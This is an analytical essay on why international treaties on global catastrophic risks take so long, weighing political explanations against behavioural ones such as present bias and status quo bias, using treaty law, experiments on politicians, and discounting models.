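# Why international agreements on global catastrophic risks are slow: behavioural and political explanations

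## How international agreements are made, and what counts as delay

A global catastrophic risk is one that could kill or gravely injure a large part of humanity. The usual examples are nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and extreme climate change, and many researchers now add the most capable AI systems. No state can keep such a danger out at its own border, so governments try to agree on common rules, and this has often taken them years or decades. Lawyers, political scientists and psychologists have tried to explain why, but they disagree about whether the governments that held back were making a mistake. The answer depends on how states make agreements and on when it is fair to call one late.

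A treaty is the strictest form of international agreement. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so conventions, protocols and pacts can all be treaties. Soft law consists of declarations, principles and pledges that states adopt without taking on legal duties. According to *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), a guide to human rights terms, states often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are only stating aspirations. A norm is broader than a treaty or soft law. It is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not it is written down. Soft law can later become binding. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights began as soft law in 1948, but its provisions have since become binding as customary law, which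 develops from what states do and accept as obligatory.

### From a warning to a rule in force

A treaty on a danger usually starts when scientists, officials or campaigners warn governments that something harmful is under way. Ministers and their advisers then decide whether to put it on an agenda. The law of treaties does not require them to respond, so inaction at this stage can continue indefinitely. It also leaves little record, because no government has to vote against a treaty that nobody has proposed.

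The next step is a mandate, a decision by some body of states to open negotiations. The states in that body can take as long as they like to decide. A tobacco treaty lacked money and political support until 1998, when a new head of the World Health Organization (WHO) made it a priority. The WHO's assembly then set up a negotiating body by resolution, and a working group prepared draft provisions for it, which WHO (2000) published before the first session. Negotiators met six times between October 2000 and February 2003 (American Society of International Law, *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*).

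A successful negotiation ends with adoption, which fixes the wording of the text but does not oblige states to carry it out. Under the Vienna Convention, all the states drawing up a text must consent to its adoption. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. If talks run out of time without a text, the states need a new session or a new mandate.

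After that, each state acts for itself. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign, as can anyone with formal authorisation from one of them. For most multilateral treaties, signing is a promise to consider joining. It does not bind the state to the treaty's positive obligations, but the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Some treaties stay open for signature indefinitely. Others close on a fixed date, after which a state can usually still join in a single step called accession.

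Ratification commits a signatory to a treaty. This step gives governments time to win approval at home and pass any laws they need, so the decision now also involves legislators who took no part in the negotiations. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) notes that there is generally no time limit for ratifying a treaty that a state has signed. Even after a national parliament votes in favour, the government must still deposit a formal instrument with the treaty's official custodian.

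A ratified treaty may still bind nobody, because it must first enter into force. Negotiators usually set the conditions for this in the text, and their choice can affect how long it takes. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six accessions, while the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty states to join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by every state on an annexed list, so any one of them can hold it up for the rest. If a treaty sets no conditions, every negotiating state must consent to be bound before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, did not enter into force until 1980.

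States can act sooner by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratifications, although a state can normally leave that arrangement by giving notice. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state that has joined it is not bound by a later amendment until it accepts that too. When a danger changes quickly, states therefore have to repeat much of the process each time the rules need tightening.

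### Consent and consensus

Under the consent rule, a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. By default, a state that does nothing keeps the freedom it had before. *Against Consent* (Guzman, 2012) gives the example of a river. Unless an existing rule forbids it, the upstream state may pollute, and the downstream state has to persuade, pay or threaten it to stop. The upstream state has the stronger bargaining position because it can keep polluting if the talks fail.

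Suppose a ban would make two states better off by 10 each and a third worse off by 4. Together they would gain 16, but the third has no reason to consent unless the others give it something worth more than 4. States do make such concessions. Guzman thinks these fall well short of solving the problem, because any state whose consent is needed can become a holdout, a party that delays agreement to get better terms. He adds that states often reach agreement only by weakening the text.

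There are two main reasons to keep the consent rule. International law has almost no coercive enforcement, so a government may well ignore a rule that others imposed on it, and consent gives a rule legitimacy. Guzman accepts both points but thinks lawyers overrate them. Many developing countries consented to the world trade system's rules on intellectual property because membership depended on it, yet their compliance has been a persistent problem. States constantly break the prohibition on war crimes, but it is still worth having if it makes war crimes rarer. Guzman would like states to give more weight to the soft law that international organisations and tribunals produce. He thinks the existing exceptions to consent, such as customary law and the powers of the UN Security Council, are too weak for the largest problems.

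Guzman's claim that only changes which benefit every affected state can pass is a little too strong. The consent rule by itself gives a reluctant state the right to stay out, but it does not stop fifty willing states from binding one another. This may matter little for a global catastrophic risk, because a single state outside the treaty might produce enough of the danger to undo everyone else's restraint, and the willing states may refuse to restrain themselves until it joins.

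Consensus gives each state a veto at an earlier stage, over the wording, because a proposal passes only if no state objects. This is a weaker requirement than unanimity. A delegation can dislike a text, put its reservations on the record and still let the text through, as the secretariat of the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, explains in a note on its working methods (2007). Where the rules also allow voting, any member can insist on a vote, but delegations seldom do. UNCITRAL agreed in 1968 to prefer consensus and to vote when it failed. By 2007 it had held one formal vote, in 1978, in a dispute about moving its secretariat to Vienna.

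States are more likely to be able to live with a text they adopt by consensus. But the text is cut down to what the least willing participant will tolerate, or no text is agreed at all. The secretariat observes that where consensus is the only permitted method, one participant can "hold the others to ransom."

The Arms Trade Treaty, which covers sales of conventional weapons, shows how much this choice of procedure can matter. Its final negotiating conference in 2013 needed consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text on the last day, as the Arms Control Association's *Arms Trade Treaty Moves to UN Assembly* reported. More than 90 countries then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could decide. The Assembly adopted it the following week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General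 Assembly Say 'Yes' to Arms Trade Treaty*. Changing the forum removed the veto within days, but the consent rule still applied. The three objectors could still stay out, and the treaty needed fifty ratifications before it could bind the states that had voted for it.

### Frameworks first, protocols later

Negotiators who cannot settle everything at once often start with a framework convention, which sets out objectives, broad commitments and a system for taking decisions. They leave specific measures to later treaties called protocols. Matz-Lück (2009) points out in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* that framework conventions have no legal definition or fixed model, and states have used them mainly for the environment. UNECE (2015), the UN's economic commission for Europe, lists eight protocols to the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution. The tobacco convention also leaves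 matters such as advertising, smuggling and legal liability open for protocols.

The case for splitting an agreement into a framework convention and later protocols is that smaller pieces are easier to agree on. *From public health to international law*, an article written as the tobacco talks were getting under way, stresses that states can begin with cooperation on broad goals and take each hard issue separately. But each protocol is a separate agreement that states must sign and ratify separately, according to the treaty glossary of the UN portal InforMEA. A framework convention can therefore arrive years before the measures that would reduce the danger, and the delay looks shorter if "the agreement" is dated from the framework rather than from the first protocol that sets limits. Soft law raises the same difficulty, because a declaration needs no ratification and can be ready in months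 but may not change what states do.

### Late compared with what?

Delay is the time between when an agreement should or could have been made and when it was made. The actual date is on record, though comparing treaties requires using the same stage for each, such as adoption or entry into force. The date when an agreement should or could have been made is harder to establish, and people who disagree about whether states are slow often have different dates in mind.

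One way to judge delay is to compare a negotiation with the time similar agreements took. This comparison is easy to make and shows whether a case is unusual, but not whether the usual pace is good enough. It also makes past negotiations look faster than they were, because those that never produced a treaty have no completion time and tend to be left out of the average.

Delay can also be measured against the danger itself. By this measure, an agreement is late if it takes effect after the last date when it could have prevented the harm. This is the most relevant comparison for most purposes, but it requires forecasting how fast the danger will grow and how long the remedy will take to work, and for new technologies both forecasts are often guesses.

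The remaining baseline is mutual benefit. By this standard, an agreement first became available when some set of terms would have left every party better off than its default, counting any compensation the parties could have paid one another. Delay after that date is a loss to every party. This baseline is hard to apply because outsiders do not see what a government values, so they can always explain a state's refusal to sign by saying that the terms cannot have been good enough for it.

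A treaty can be faster than comparable treaties and still come too late to prevent the harm. In an invented case, scientists warn governments in year 0 that a gas used in refrigeration is building up in the air. The stock doubles every three years, and in year 15 it will reach 32 times its starting level, at which point harvests fail across half the world. Comparable treaties have taken fourteen years from warning to entry into force, and this one takes ten. But factories need seven years to convert and emit at the old rate until they finish. If they start when the treaty enters into force, they finish in year 17, two years after the stock reaches that level.

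The treaty came into force in year 10, four years earlier than precedent would suggest but two years too late to prevent the harvests from failing. Conversion ends in year 17, so the treaty had to be in force by year 8. But there was no substitute for the gas until year 9. Under a ban before then, several hot countries whose own harvests were safe would have lost more lives to spoiled food and vaccines than under the default, and no payment could have made up for that loss. The states therefore did well by the mutual-benefit baseline, since they had a rule in force one year after an agreement that suited everyone became possible.

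Suppose instead that the substitute was ready in year 2. The treaty's dates and the precedent are the same, but eight years passed in which every state could have been better off, which is a different and more puzzling kind of failure.

### Misjudged interests or conflicting ones

Explanations for the eight years are either behavioural or political. In behavioural explanations, the people who decide misjudge their own interests. Ministers might have put off a cheap change because its costs were immediate and the benefit to harvests would come later, or kept the old gas because it was the one they already had. In political explanations, the people who decide judge their interests well but still fail to agree. Each government might have wanted the ban but held out for a larger share of the gains, doubted that the others would comply, or answered to a domestic manufacturer that stood to lose.

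Political explanations draw heavily on rational-choice theory, which treats a state as a single actor that pursues its interests consistently. Van Aaken, in *Behavioral International Law and Economics*, summarises this approach as holding that states conclude treaties when they expect to gain more from cooperating than from not cooperating. She argues that experiments on human judgement may supply further reasons why states are reluctant to conclude treaties. Negotiators, for instance, tend to overrate what they are giving up and underrate what the other side concedes, so a fair exchange looks bad to both. Broude (2015), in *Behavioral International Law*, asks why the law on global warming has developed so slowly when other law has developed fast. Broude likewise regards behavioural research as a complement to the economic approach, and only in some cases a replacement for it.

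The phrase "status quo bias" has two meanings. Guzman writes that the consent requirement has a "status quo bias" because the procedure would favour existing law even if every official reasoned perfectly. Psychologists use the phrase for a person's preference for an existing arrangement over a better one because it is the existing one. The sections that follow use the psychological meaning.

A list of dates will not show whether the behavioural or the political explanations are right, because a mistaken refusal and a calculated one look the same from outside. But the two kinds of refusal call for different remedies. If decision-makers are misjudging a good offer, presenting the same terms differently, or changing what happens to a state that stays silent, should persuade more of them to join. If they understand the offer and dislike it, somebody has to improve the terms, pay them, or find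 a way to check that the others comply.

The mutual-benefit baseline also limits how much behavioural factors can explain on their own. If no available terms would have left every party better off, unbiased governments would also have refused, and correcting governments' judgement would not have produced a treaty that all of them joined. In the first version of the refrigeration case, bias explains almost nothing, unless it also kept governments from funding the search for a substitute sooner.

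## Can the biases of individuals explain what states do?

Behavioural explanations of delay start from findings about people, such as status quo bias and present bias, the habit of repeatedly putting off a worthwhile act because its burdens are immediate. But a state's response to a treaty passes through ministries, a cabinet, a delegation and often a parliament. Sceptics think individual errors disappear in this process. Van Aaken quotes Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who apply rational-choice theory to international law, as writing that such errors "might have few if any macro effects on international relations." José Alvarez, another international lawyer, warned of "pop psychology without people."

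Van Aaken finds Goldsmith and Posner's claim ambiguous. It could mean that officials do not make the errors, or that they do but the errors cancel out. Experiments on officials can test the first reading. Whether the errors cancel out depends on how governments reach decisions.

### Three objections and Broude's replies

Critics object that psychology studies individuals while international law is mostly about states. Broude replies that rational-choice scholars also treat the state as a single person, but a perfectly rational one, and must explain how fallible officials produce such a state. Competition might eliminate irrational states, as it bankrupts firms with bad judgement, but states almost never fail in this way (Newfoundland, which lost self-government in 1934 over its debts, is a rare exception), and research finds that some firms with poor judgement prosper anyway. Procedures inside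 the government might also correct officials' errors. Broude admits that nobody really knows how the biases of different officials combine, so he rejects applying laboratory results directly to states. A researcher would have to show that states themselves depart from rationality in a consistent way, or else study the groups and individuals who decide for them.

This answer is fair but incomplete. It shows that the perfectly rational state is an assumption too, but it gives no reason to think that bias delayed any particular treaty. Broude suggests that the burden of proof may rest on the rationalists, because their assumptions are stricter. Van Aaken places it on the behaviouralists, because their theory has to explain more than the older one does. She seems to be right about delay, since models of bargaining and free-riding already predict plenty of it.

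The next objection is that the evidence comes from laboratories, and nobody can run an experiment on states. Broude suggests that researchers can instead apply a finding from another field to a legal question, run experiments on relevant people such as trade officials or military commanders, or look for patterns in what states have done. He admits that borrowing findings is weak, because a result from college students may not hold for criminals, and one from criminals may not hold for war criminals. He is more hopeful about the historical record, because there are fewer than 200 states and their dealings are well documented. However, there have been few treaties on global catastrophic risks, and they differ in cost, technology and membership all at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a bias.

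Another objection is that behavioural research is less parsimonious than rational choice, which explains much with few assumptions. Psychologists have found so many biases, some of them contradictory, that even Broude calls generalising dangerous. He replies that rational choice sacrifices accuracy for simplicity, and that behavioural research need not be a theory of everything. But the objection is more serious than he allows when it comes to explaining delay. A researcher can blame status quo bias if a government refuses to sign, and over-optimism if it signs too hastily. If some bias can be found to fit either outcome, citing one afterwards does not explain what happened. The researcher needs to name the bias, and what it predicts, before looking at the result.

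Broude's article argues for researching whether individuals' biases explain what states do, but it does not report any finding that a bias delayed a treaty. He calls his applications, including one on treaty reform, "research briefs and proposals" and warns readers not to mistake them for actual behavioural research.

### Van Aaken's programme

Van Aaken reached similar conclusions independently, and read Broude's working paper only after finishing her own. Her research programme combines the economic analysis of international law with behavioural economics and political psychology, the study of how leaders make judgements and decisions. Political psychologists had mostly studied wars and security crises and left out law.

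She separates the rationality of individuals from the rationality of the state, which gives four combinations. Biased individuals can produce a biased state, but they can also produce a rational one if their errors cancel or their advisers correct them. Rational individuals can produce a rational state, but they do not always. For example, a country may reject a beneficial trade agreement even though its politicians understand the benefits, because voters dwell on the jobs they might lose and would punish a yes vote.

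Van Aaken also counts commons problems, in which choices that are sensible for each actor leave everyone worse off, as a form of bias. That stretches the idea of bias too far, because a state that free-rides has not misjudged anything.

Van Aaken's main legal application concerns defaults. States must opt in to a treaty, whereas customary law is closer to opt-out, because it binds any state that did not persistently object while the custom was forming. People join opt-out schemes more often than opt-in ones, and van Aaken thinks the same may hold for states. She mentions the World Trade Organization, whose members once had to agree by consensus to adopt a ruling in a trade dispute. Now a ruling stands unless they agree by consensus to reject it. But this change also removed the losing side's veto, which would matter just as much to perfectly rational governments, so it is not evidence that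 states are biased towards doing nothing.

### Experiments on people who decide

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave the same decision tasks to sitting politicians and to citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Two of the researchers later wrote in Good Authority (*This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, 2018) that the politicians answered on tablets and laptops during face-to-face interviews.

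In the first task, 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens chose between a certain and a risky response to a disease. The outcomes were worded as gains for some participants and as losses for others. In another, 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens voted on whether to put a further $100 million into a government loan programme that had failed to recover its original investment. A third measured how large a later payoff had to be for people to wait two years for it. The estimates below come from the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

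| Measure | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble, outcomes worded as gains | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the gamble, outcomes worded as losses | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend the loan programme | 84% | 71% |
| Voted to extend after a $50 million shortfall | 86% | 72% |
| Voted to extend after a $200 million shortfall | 81% | 70% |
| Average payoff needed to wait two years (study's scale) | 14.3 | 14.6 |

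In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2018) asked 440 local politicians in the United States to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, with the options worded as either gains or losses. The wording shifted the politicians' answers by 39 percentage points, compared with 35 for citizens. If the effect carries over to treaties, a government that thinks of an agreement as giving something up may prefer to gamble on going without one.

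Sheffer and colleagues interpret the loan result as evidence that politicians are more prone than citizens to keep spending because of past losses, but the wording of the task leaves room for doubt. Officials forecast that the extra $100 million would be recovered in full, along with the shortfall, so anyone who believed them had a good reason to vote yes regardless of past losses. Politicians were also no more willing to continue after a larger shortfall. Their support was slightly lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. Politicians may instead trust official forecasts more than citizens do.

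The researchers also found that politicians are more likely than citizens to stick with a policy when it is described as the status quo. This result is the most relevant to treaties, because a reluctant government falls back on existing law.

The two groups were about equally patient. Good Authority adds that politicians discount the future especially steeply when they expect an election during the wait, but the pooled figures in the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* do not support this. The average payoff that politicians required rose from 14.0 without an election to 14.65 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Steep discounting also differs from present bias, because someone can care little about the future and still carry out every plan on time.

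These tasks were about domestic policy, but *No False Promises* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2017) reports an experiment about a treaty. The 95 subjects were American policy elites, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators, civil servants and business executives, with an average of 22 years' experience. Each read about a trade agreement and estimated how likely they would be to sign it. For some of them, chosen at random, the agreement had a mechanism that promptly punished violators. The researchers then told everyone that their own country had a 50 per cent chance of failing to comply, mentioned that this could damage its credibility, and asked again.

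Willingness to sign fell by about 15 percentage points on average. Most subjects had first put their chance of signing above 60 per cent, and afterwards most put it at 60 per cent or lower. The punishment mechanism added only 3 points to the drop, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suspect that the subjects feared for their country's reputation or expected others to stop cooperating with it.

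The researchers also measured patience, using twenty choices between $100 in thirty days and a larger sum in sixty. These elites varied widely but were more patient on average than the students and members of the public in earlier studies. The more patient ones were more put off by the risk of default, and a two-standard-deviation increase in patience was associated with a further drop of about 11 percentage points. This is only a correlation, but it is evidence against the idea that short-sighted leaders delay treaties. Leaders who think far ahead may hesitate longer over a promise that their country might break. Because both payments lay in the future, the task could reveal little about the extra weight people give to immediate rewards.

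Other evidence is scattered. In the studies that van Aaken reviews, elites tended to be less averse to losses than other people, more trusting and better at anticipating how others would reason. Company managers, however, were more over-optimistic than the general population. The endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it, sometimes disappeared when people acted on behalf of someone else. How elites compare with everyone else therefore depends on the bias. They seem less averse to losses, about equally affected by framing and more attached to the status quo. Elites in the American sample were less impatient than other people, while the politicians in the three other countries were about equally impatient.

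### From the official to the government

Van Aaken reports that groups have much the same biases as individuals, but that some become stronger in a group and others weaker. Broude cites theoretical work by Norbert Kerr and colleagues in which the size of a group's bias depends on how the group turns individual preferences into a decision. Suppose, for example, that a cabinet of five ministers votes by majority on a treaty that would benefit their country, and that each minister has a 40 per cent chance of rejecting it out of bias, independently of the others. The cabinet then rejects the treaty about 32 per cent of the time, so voting weakens the bias. If each minister's chance of rejecting it is 60 per cent, the cabinet does so about 68 per cent of the time, so voting strengthens the bias.

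If every minister has a veto, at least one of them will block the treaty about 92 per cent of the time, even with the lower figure of 40 per cent. Governments often work more like this than like a committee that votes, because several ministries may have to approve a text. The ministers' errors may not be independent, though. If all five rely on the same briefing, they will all be right or wrong together, and the chance of rejection stays at 40 per cent under either rule.

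Group discussion can improve or worsen decisions. The psychologist Irving Janis used "groupthink" to describe the tendency of close-knit groups to ignore outside warnings, grow overconfident and press their members to agree. Later research has supported parts of his theory and challenged others. A cabinet affected by groupthink might dismiss a scientific warning that several of its members would have taken seriously on their own. Van Aaken lists some remedies: the leader can withhold an opinion, members can invite dissent, and independent experts can join the discussion. A delegation abroad may have less chance to correct an error, since it usually works from instructions that its government has already settled.

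Who gets promoted also matters. Broude notes signs that risk-takers are more likely than others to rise to the top in business. If the same is true in politics, leaders may be less afraid of losses than the officials who brief them.

Some group behaviour only looks like bias. Lawyers who draft corporate bonds keep reusing poor standard clauses. One explanation Broude cites is that a lawyer's reputation suffers more when an unusual clause fails than when a common one does. Broude asks whether government lawyers rely on existing law in a similar way when they advise on climate or trade agreements. They may well do so, but if they are protecting their careers, they are not necessarily making an error of judgement.

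### Four tests for a bias explanation

Anyone who claims that a bias delayed an agreement should be able to show four things.

One test of such an explanation is whether the people who made the decision had the bias. Studies of students are weak evidence of this, and studies of politicians are better, though a member of parliament who votes on ratification may never have taken part in a negotiation. There is fairly good evidence that politicians have status quo bias, but not that they are unusually impatient.

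A leader's private misjudgement explains little about what a state does if the cabinet overruled it, so an explanation based on individual bias needs evidence that the bias still influenced the final decision. Minutes and memoirs can show whether advisers challenged a minister's error, and whether the government's final position differed from what its officials had recommended.

A government that changes its answer when only the wording of an offer changes, while the terms, the costs and the other members' commitments stay the same, would be evidence of the bias, because self-interest does not predict such a change. Delay alone is not enough evidence, since holdouts and free-riders also delay. Framing explanations need special care because the researcher has to decide who was facing a loss, and the same treaty can be a gain for the country and a threat to the politician who must defend it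 at the next election.

A bias can explain why some agreements take longer than others only if it was stronger where the delay was longer. Human psychology is much the same from one negotiation to the next, yet international law develops at different speeds. Broude points out that international lawyers of the late 1940s would hardly have understood a legal right to self-determination, and that twenty years later it was among the highest norms in international law. A constant preference for the status quo cannot explain why that change came quickly while rules on global warming came slowly. An explanation based on bias has to identify something that triggered the bias in one case and not in the other, such as costs that came sooner, and then show that the same factor accompanies delay in other agreements.

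## Present bias: costs now, benefits later

Present bias comes with a formula, so anyone who blames it for a delayed treaty can work out in advance what it predicts. The starting point is ordinary discounting, in which a pay-off a year away counts for a fraction δ of the same pay-off today, a pay-off two years away for δ², and so on. The quasi-hyperbolic model multiplies every future pay-off by a second fraction, β, as well. A series of pay-offs u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on is then worth this much today:

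u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

If β is 1, this is ordinary discounting. If β is below 1, it reduces the value of all future payoffs by the same proportion, so they lose value compared with today's payoffs but not compared with one another. A person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 would take $100 today over $150 in a year. They would also choose $150 in six years over $100 in five, but once the five years had passed, they would prefer the $100. Economists call this reversal time inconsistency.

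Suppose a government with the same β and δ can sign a treaty that costs 4 in the year of signing and brings a later benefit of 10, which falls by 1 for each year of delay. Signing now is worth −4 + 0.5 × 10 = 1. Signing next year is worth 0.5 × (9 − 4) = 2.5, because next year's cost is also in the future and so counts for half.

| Year | Benefit if signed that year | Signing at once, as judged that year | Signing a year later, as judged that year |
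|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7 | −0.5 | 1 |

An unbiased government would sign in year 0 and gain 6. The biased government waits because it expects to sign later, and a year later it waits again for the same reason. By year 3, signing immediately looks worse to it than never signing, but signing the next year still looks worthwhile, so ministers can keep sincerely promising to sign.

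The result changes if the government foresees its own behaviour. Collins, in *Commitment*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls such an actor "sophisticated". A sophisticated government knows that it will refuse in year 3. In year 2 it is indifferent between signing and never signing, so suppose it would not sign then either. Year 1 is then its last chance to sign, so it signs. In year 0 it foresees this, so it waits, but only for one year. In this example, a long delay occurs only if the government is biased and also keeps misjudging what it will do later.

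The condition for acting now follows from comparing the two options. Let c be the cost, b the benefit and L the yearly loss from delay. Signing now is worth −c + βb, and signing next year is worth β(b − L − c). Signing now is better if

L > c(1 − β)/β

which is 4 in the example. The benefit b has dropped out. It still matters for whether signing now beats never signing, which requires βb > c, but a larger benefit does nothing to make this year better than next year. Telling a present-biased government that the stakes are enormous will not hurry it unless waiting also becomes expensive. The threshold is also sensitive to β. With β at 0.8 it falls from 4 to 1, and with β at 0.9 to about 0.4, so a mild bias causes delay only where a year's wait costs little compared with the treaty.

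Present bias therefore explains delay best for dangers that build up slowly. If each year of delay reduced the benefit by 5 instead of 1, signing now would still be worth 1 and waiting only 0.5, so even this strongly biased government would sign at once. But it could still delay if the danger started small and doubled each year, with successive losses of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The government waits through the first three years because each loss is below the threshold. In the fourth year the loss reaches 4, but by then the benefit has fallen to 6.5 and signing looks worse than never signing. The decision to wait depends on the loss from this year's delay, which can be very small even when the danger is growing fast.

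### Other reasons why later benefits count for less

People often use "short-termism" for any tendency to neglect the future. Economists long encouraged this by using a standard model that combined every motive for preferring the present into one number, the discount rate (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002). Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues add that the usual ways of measuring people's patience tend to mix it up with their attitude to risk. But different motives lead a government to act differently. In each row below, the government values the treaty's later benefit at about half its full value.

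| Why the benefit counts for about half | Signing now | Signing next year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, with β = 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Waits |
| Steep but constant discounting, with δ = 0.93 and a benefit ten years after signing | 0.84 | 0.33 | Signs now |
| An even chance that the benefit never arrives | 1 | 0.5 | Signs now |
| A minister who leaves within the year and gives half weight to what follows | 1 | 2.5 | Waits |

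A government that discounts the future steeply judges the treaty the same way every year, except that the benefit shrinks, so if it thinks the treaty is worth signing, it will sign now. If it discounts steeply enough, it will refuse from the start and have no plan to sign later. Repeated postponement by a government that intends to sign is therefore evidence of something other than a high discount rate.

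Doubt works in a similar way, because next year's cost is as certain as this year's and waiting does not reduce it. A doubtful government therefore has a good reason to delay only if it expects to learn something by waiting, such as whether its partners keep their promises. A credible guarantee would persuade a doubtful government but not a present-biased one.

Short terms of office are the hardest explanation to tell apart from present bias, because both give exactly the same numbers. A departing minister who delays signing leaves the cost to somebody else, and the next minister nearing the end of a term does the same. But a minister with several years left will have to bear next year's cost, and so prefers to sign now. If short terms cause the delay, it should cluster towards the end of a term, whereas present bias should be as strong just after an election as just before one.

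Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, derive β itself from turnover in office. In their model, a party values public money more when it decides how to spend it. Cutting pollution today uses up a budget the party controls, while cutting it later may use up a budget its opponents control. This gives

β = (b − (1 − p)Δ)/b

where p is the chance that the party holds office later, Δ is the extra value it puts on money it controls, and b is here the weight on the cost of cutting pollution. With b at 2, Δ at 1 and an even chance of holding office, β is 0.75. If the party is certain to stay in power, β is 1. A government can thus behave exactly as if it had present bias even though nobody in it has misjudged anything, and in that case the explanation for the delay is political.

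The experiments on elites do not settle which explanation is right, because they measured patience in general and not β.

### What voters reward

Elections are thought to make present bias worse. Many accounts of policymaking assume that voters punish a government for immediate costs and give it no credit for later benefits. Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, pointed out that public opinion researchers had hardly ever tested this assumption.

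Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US counties' votes in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They also allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the vote share of the president's party rose by about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief.

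Preparedness spending won no detectable votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average over past projects, so the next project might have prevented less damage per dollar, but it could have prevented much less and still been worth more than it cost.

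Healy and Malhotra's tests suggest that voters reward disaster relief over preparedness because some relief is paid directly to individuals, rather than because voters are "myopic", as the paper's title says. Only these direct payments won votes. Relief that benefited a whole area, such as money for clearing debris, did no better than preparedness spending. Short-sighted voters should also have rewarded relief paid in the last year before an election more than relief spread over three years, but they did not. Very little preparedness money went directly to individuals, and the estimate for that part is too imprecise to show whether voters would have rewarded it.

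This is a problem for treaties on catastrophic risk, which reduce a danger for everyone but pay nobody directly. Even perfectly patient voters might give a government no credit for such a treaty.

In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) used a 2008 online survey experiment to test whether Americans' support for a policy depends on how soon its benefits arrive. Participants read about a plan to raise taxes and trim benefits in Social Security, the public pension system, to prevent a funding crisis. Some read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years, and others that it would come in forty. Support was nearly 20 per cent higher when the crisis was five years away, according to the researchers' summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013).

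The reason seems to have been doubt that the government would deliver. Timing mattered only to people with little trust in government, and it mattered less when participants were told that the reform would be easy to carry out. The effect of this reassurance is the stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled who received it, whereas people who trust the government may differ from others in many ways. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that people cared less about the distant future or expected to be dead by then. They suggest that the county data gave a contrary result because a two-year difference in the timing of spending may have been too small to show an effect.

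However, the experiment does not rule out present bias in the strict sense. Benefits five and forty years away both lie in the future, so β reduces them by the same proportion, and comparing them cannot detect present bias. A test would need a version of the reform with immediate benefits or postponed costs. Jacobs and Matthews come closer to this in their earlier conference paper, where they report that timing mattered most when the survey prompted people to think about what the reform would cost them in the short term.

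If doubt is the main problem, it is harder to win public support for a treaty than for a domestic reform, because the treaty's benefits depend on foreign governments keeping their promises as well as one's own. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found people more willing to pay higher taxes when the law reserved the money for a stated purpose. Such guarantees may win more support for a long-term policy than appeals to care about the future.

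In *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’*, a paper for the United Nations University, Day (2024) puts "presentist bias" first among five human shortcomings that make the world bad at governing catastrophic risks, and says it is worst in democracies because of their electoral cycles. Day relies on other writers for this and offers no new data. The paper defines the bias as favouring the present over the future. This covers both steep discounting and present bias, so it does not predict whether a government will refuse a treaty or keep postponing it. The claim about democracies also needs qualifying, because Harstad and Kessler cite evidence that democracies are more likely than autocracies to join environmental treaties, and they think turnover in office is part of the reason.

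### Treaties that bind the next government

A government that expects its successors to put off costly action may want to make delay harder for them. Economists call anything that does this a commitment device. A treaty can be one, because breaking it usually has worse consequences for a government than dropping a domestic policy.

If the treaty's cost instead falls a year after signing, the government with β = 0.5 values signing now at 0.5 × (9 − 4) = 2.5. It values waiting a year to sign the same treaty at 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 2, so it signs today. Delaying the cost makes the government sign sooner, even though its bias has not changed.

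Harstad and Kessler build this idea into a model of pollution treaties. Each government would like future governments to cut pollution by 1/β times as much as they will in fact choose to, which is twice as much if β is 0.5. Joining a treaty locks in the larger cut. In the standard theory without present bias, a treaty that sets the best cuts for its members together attracts at most three countries, because each one does better by staying out and enjoying the others' efforts. With present bias, the largest number m that will join is given by

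m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²)

where γ is the harm that a country's pollution does at home and ε is the harm it does to each other country. If β is 0.5 and the harm abroad is a tenth of the harm at home, ten countries join.

For climate change, ε equals γ, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. The formula then gives three members for any β between 0 and 1, so present bias adds no members. Most global catastrophic risks are more like climate change than like a polluted lake. A government that binds its successors gains protection from their neglect at home, but that neglect is a small part of the problem when most of the harm falls in other countries.

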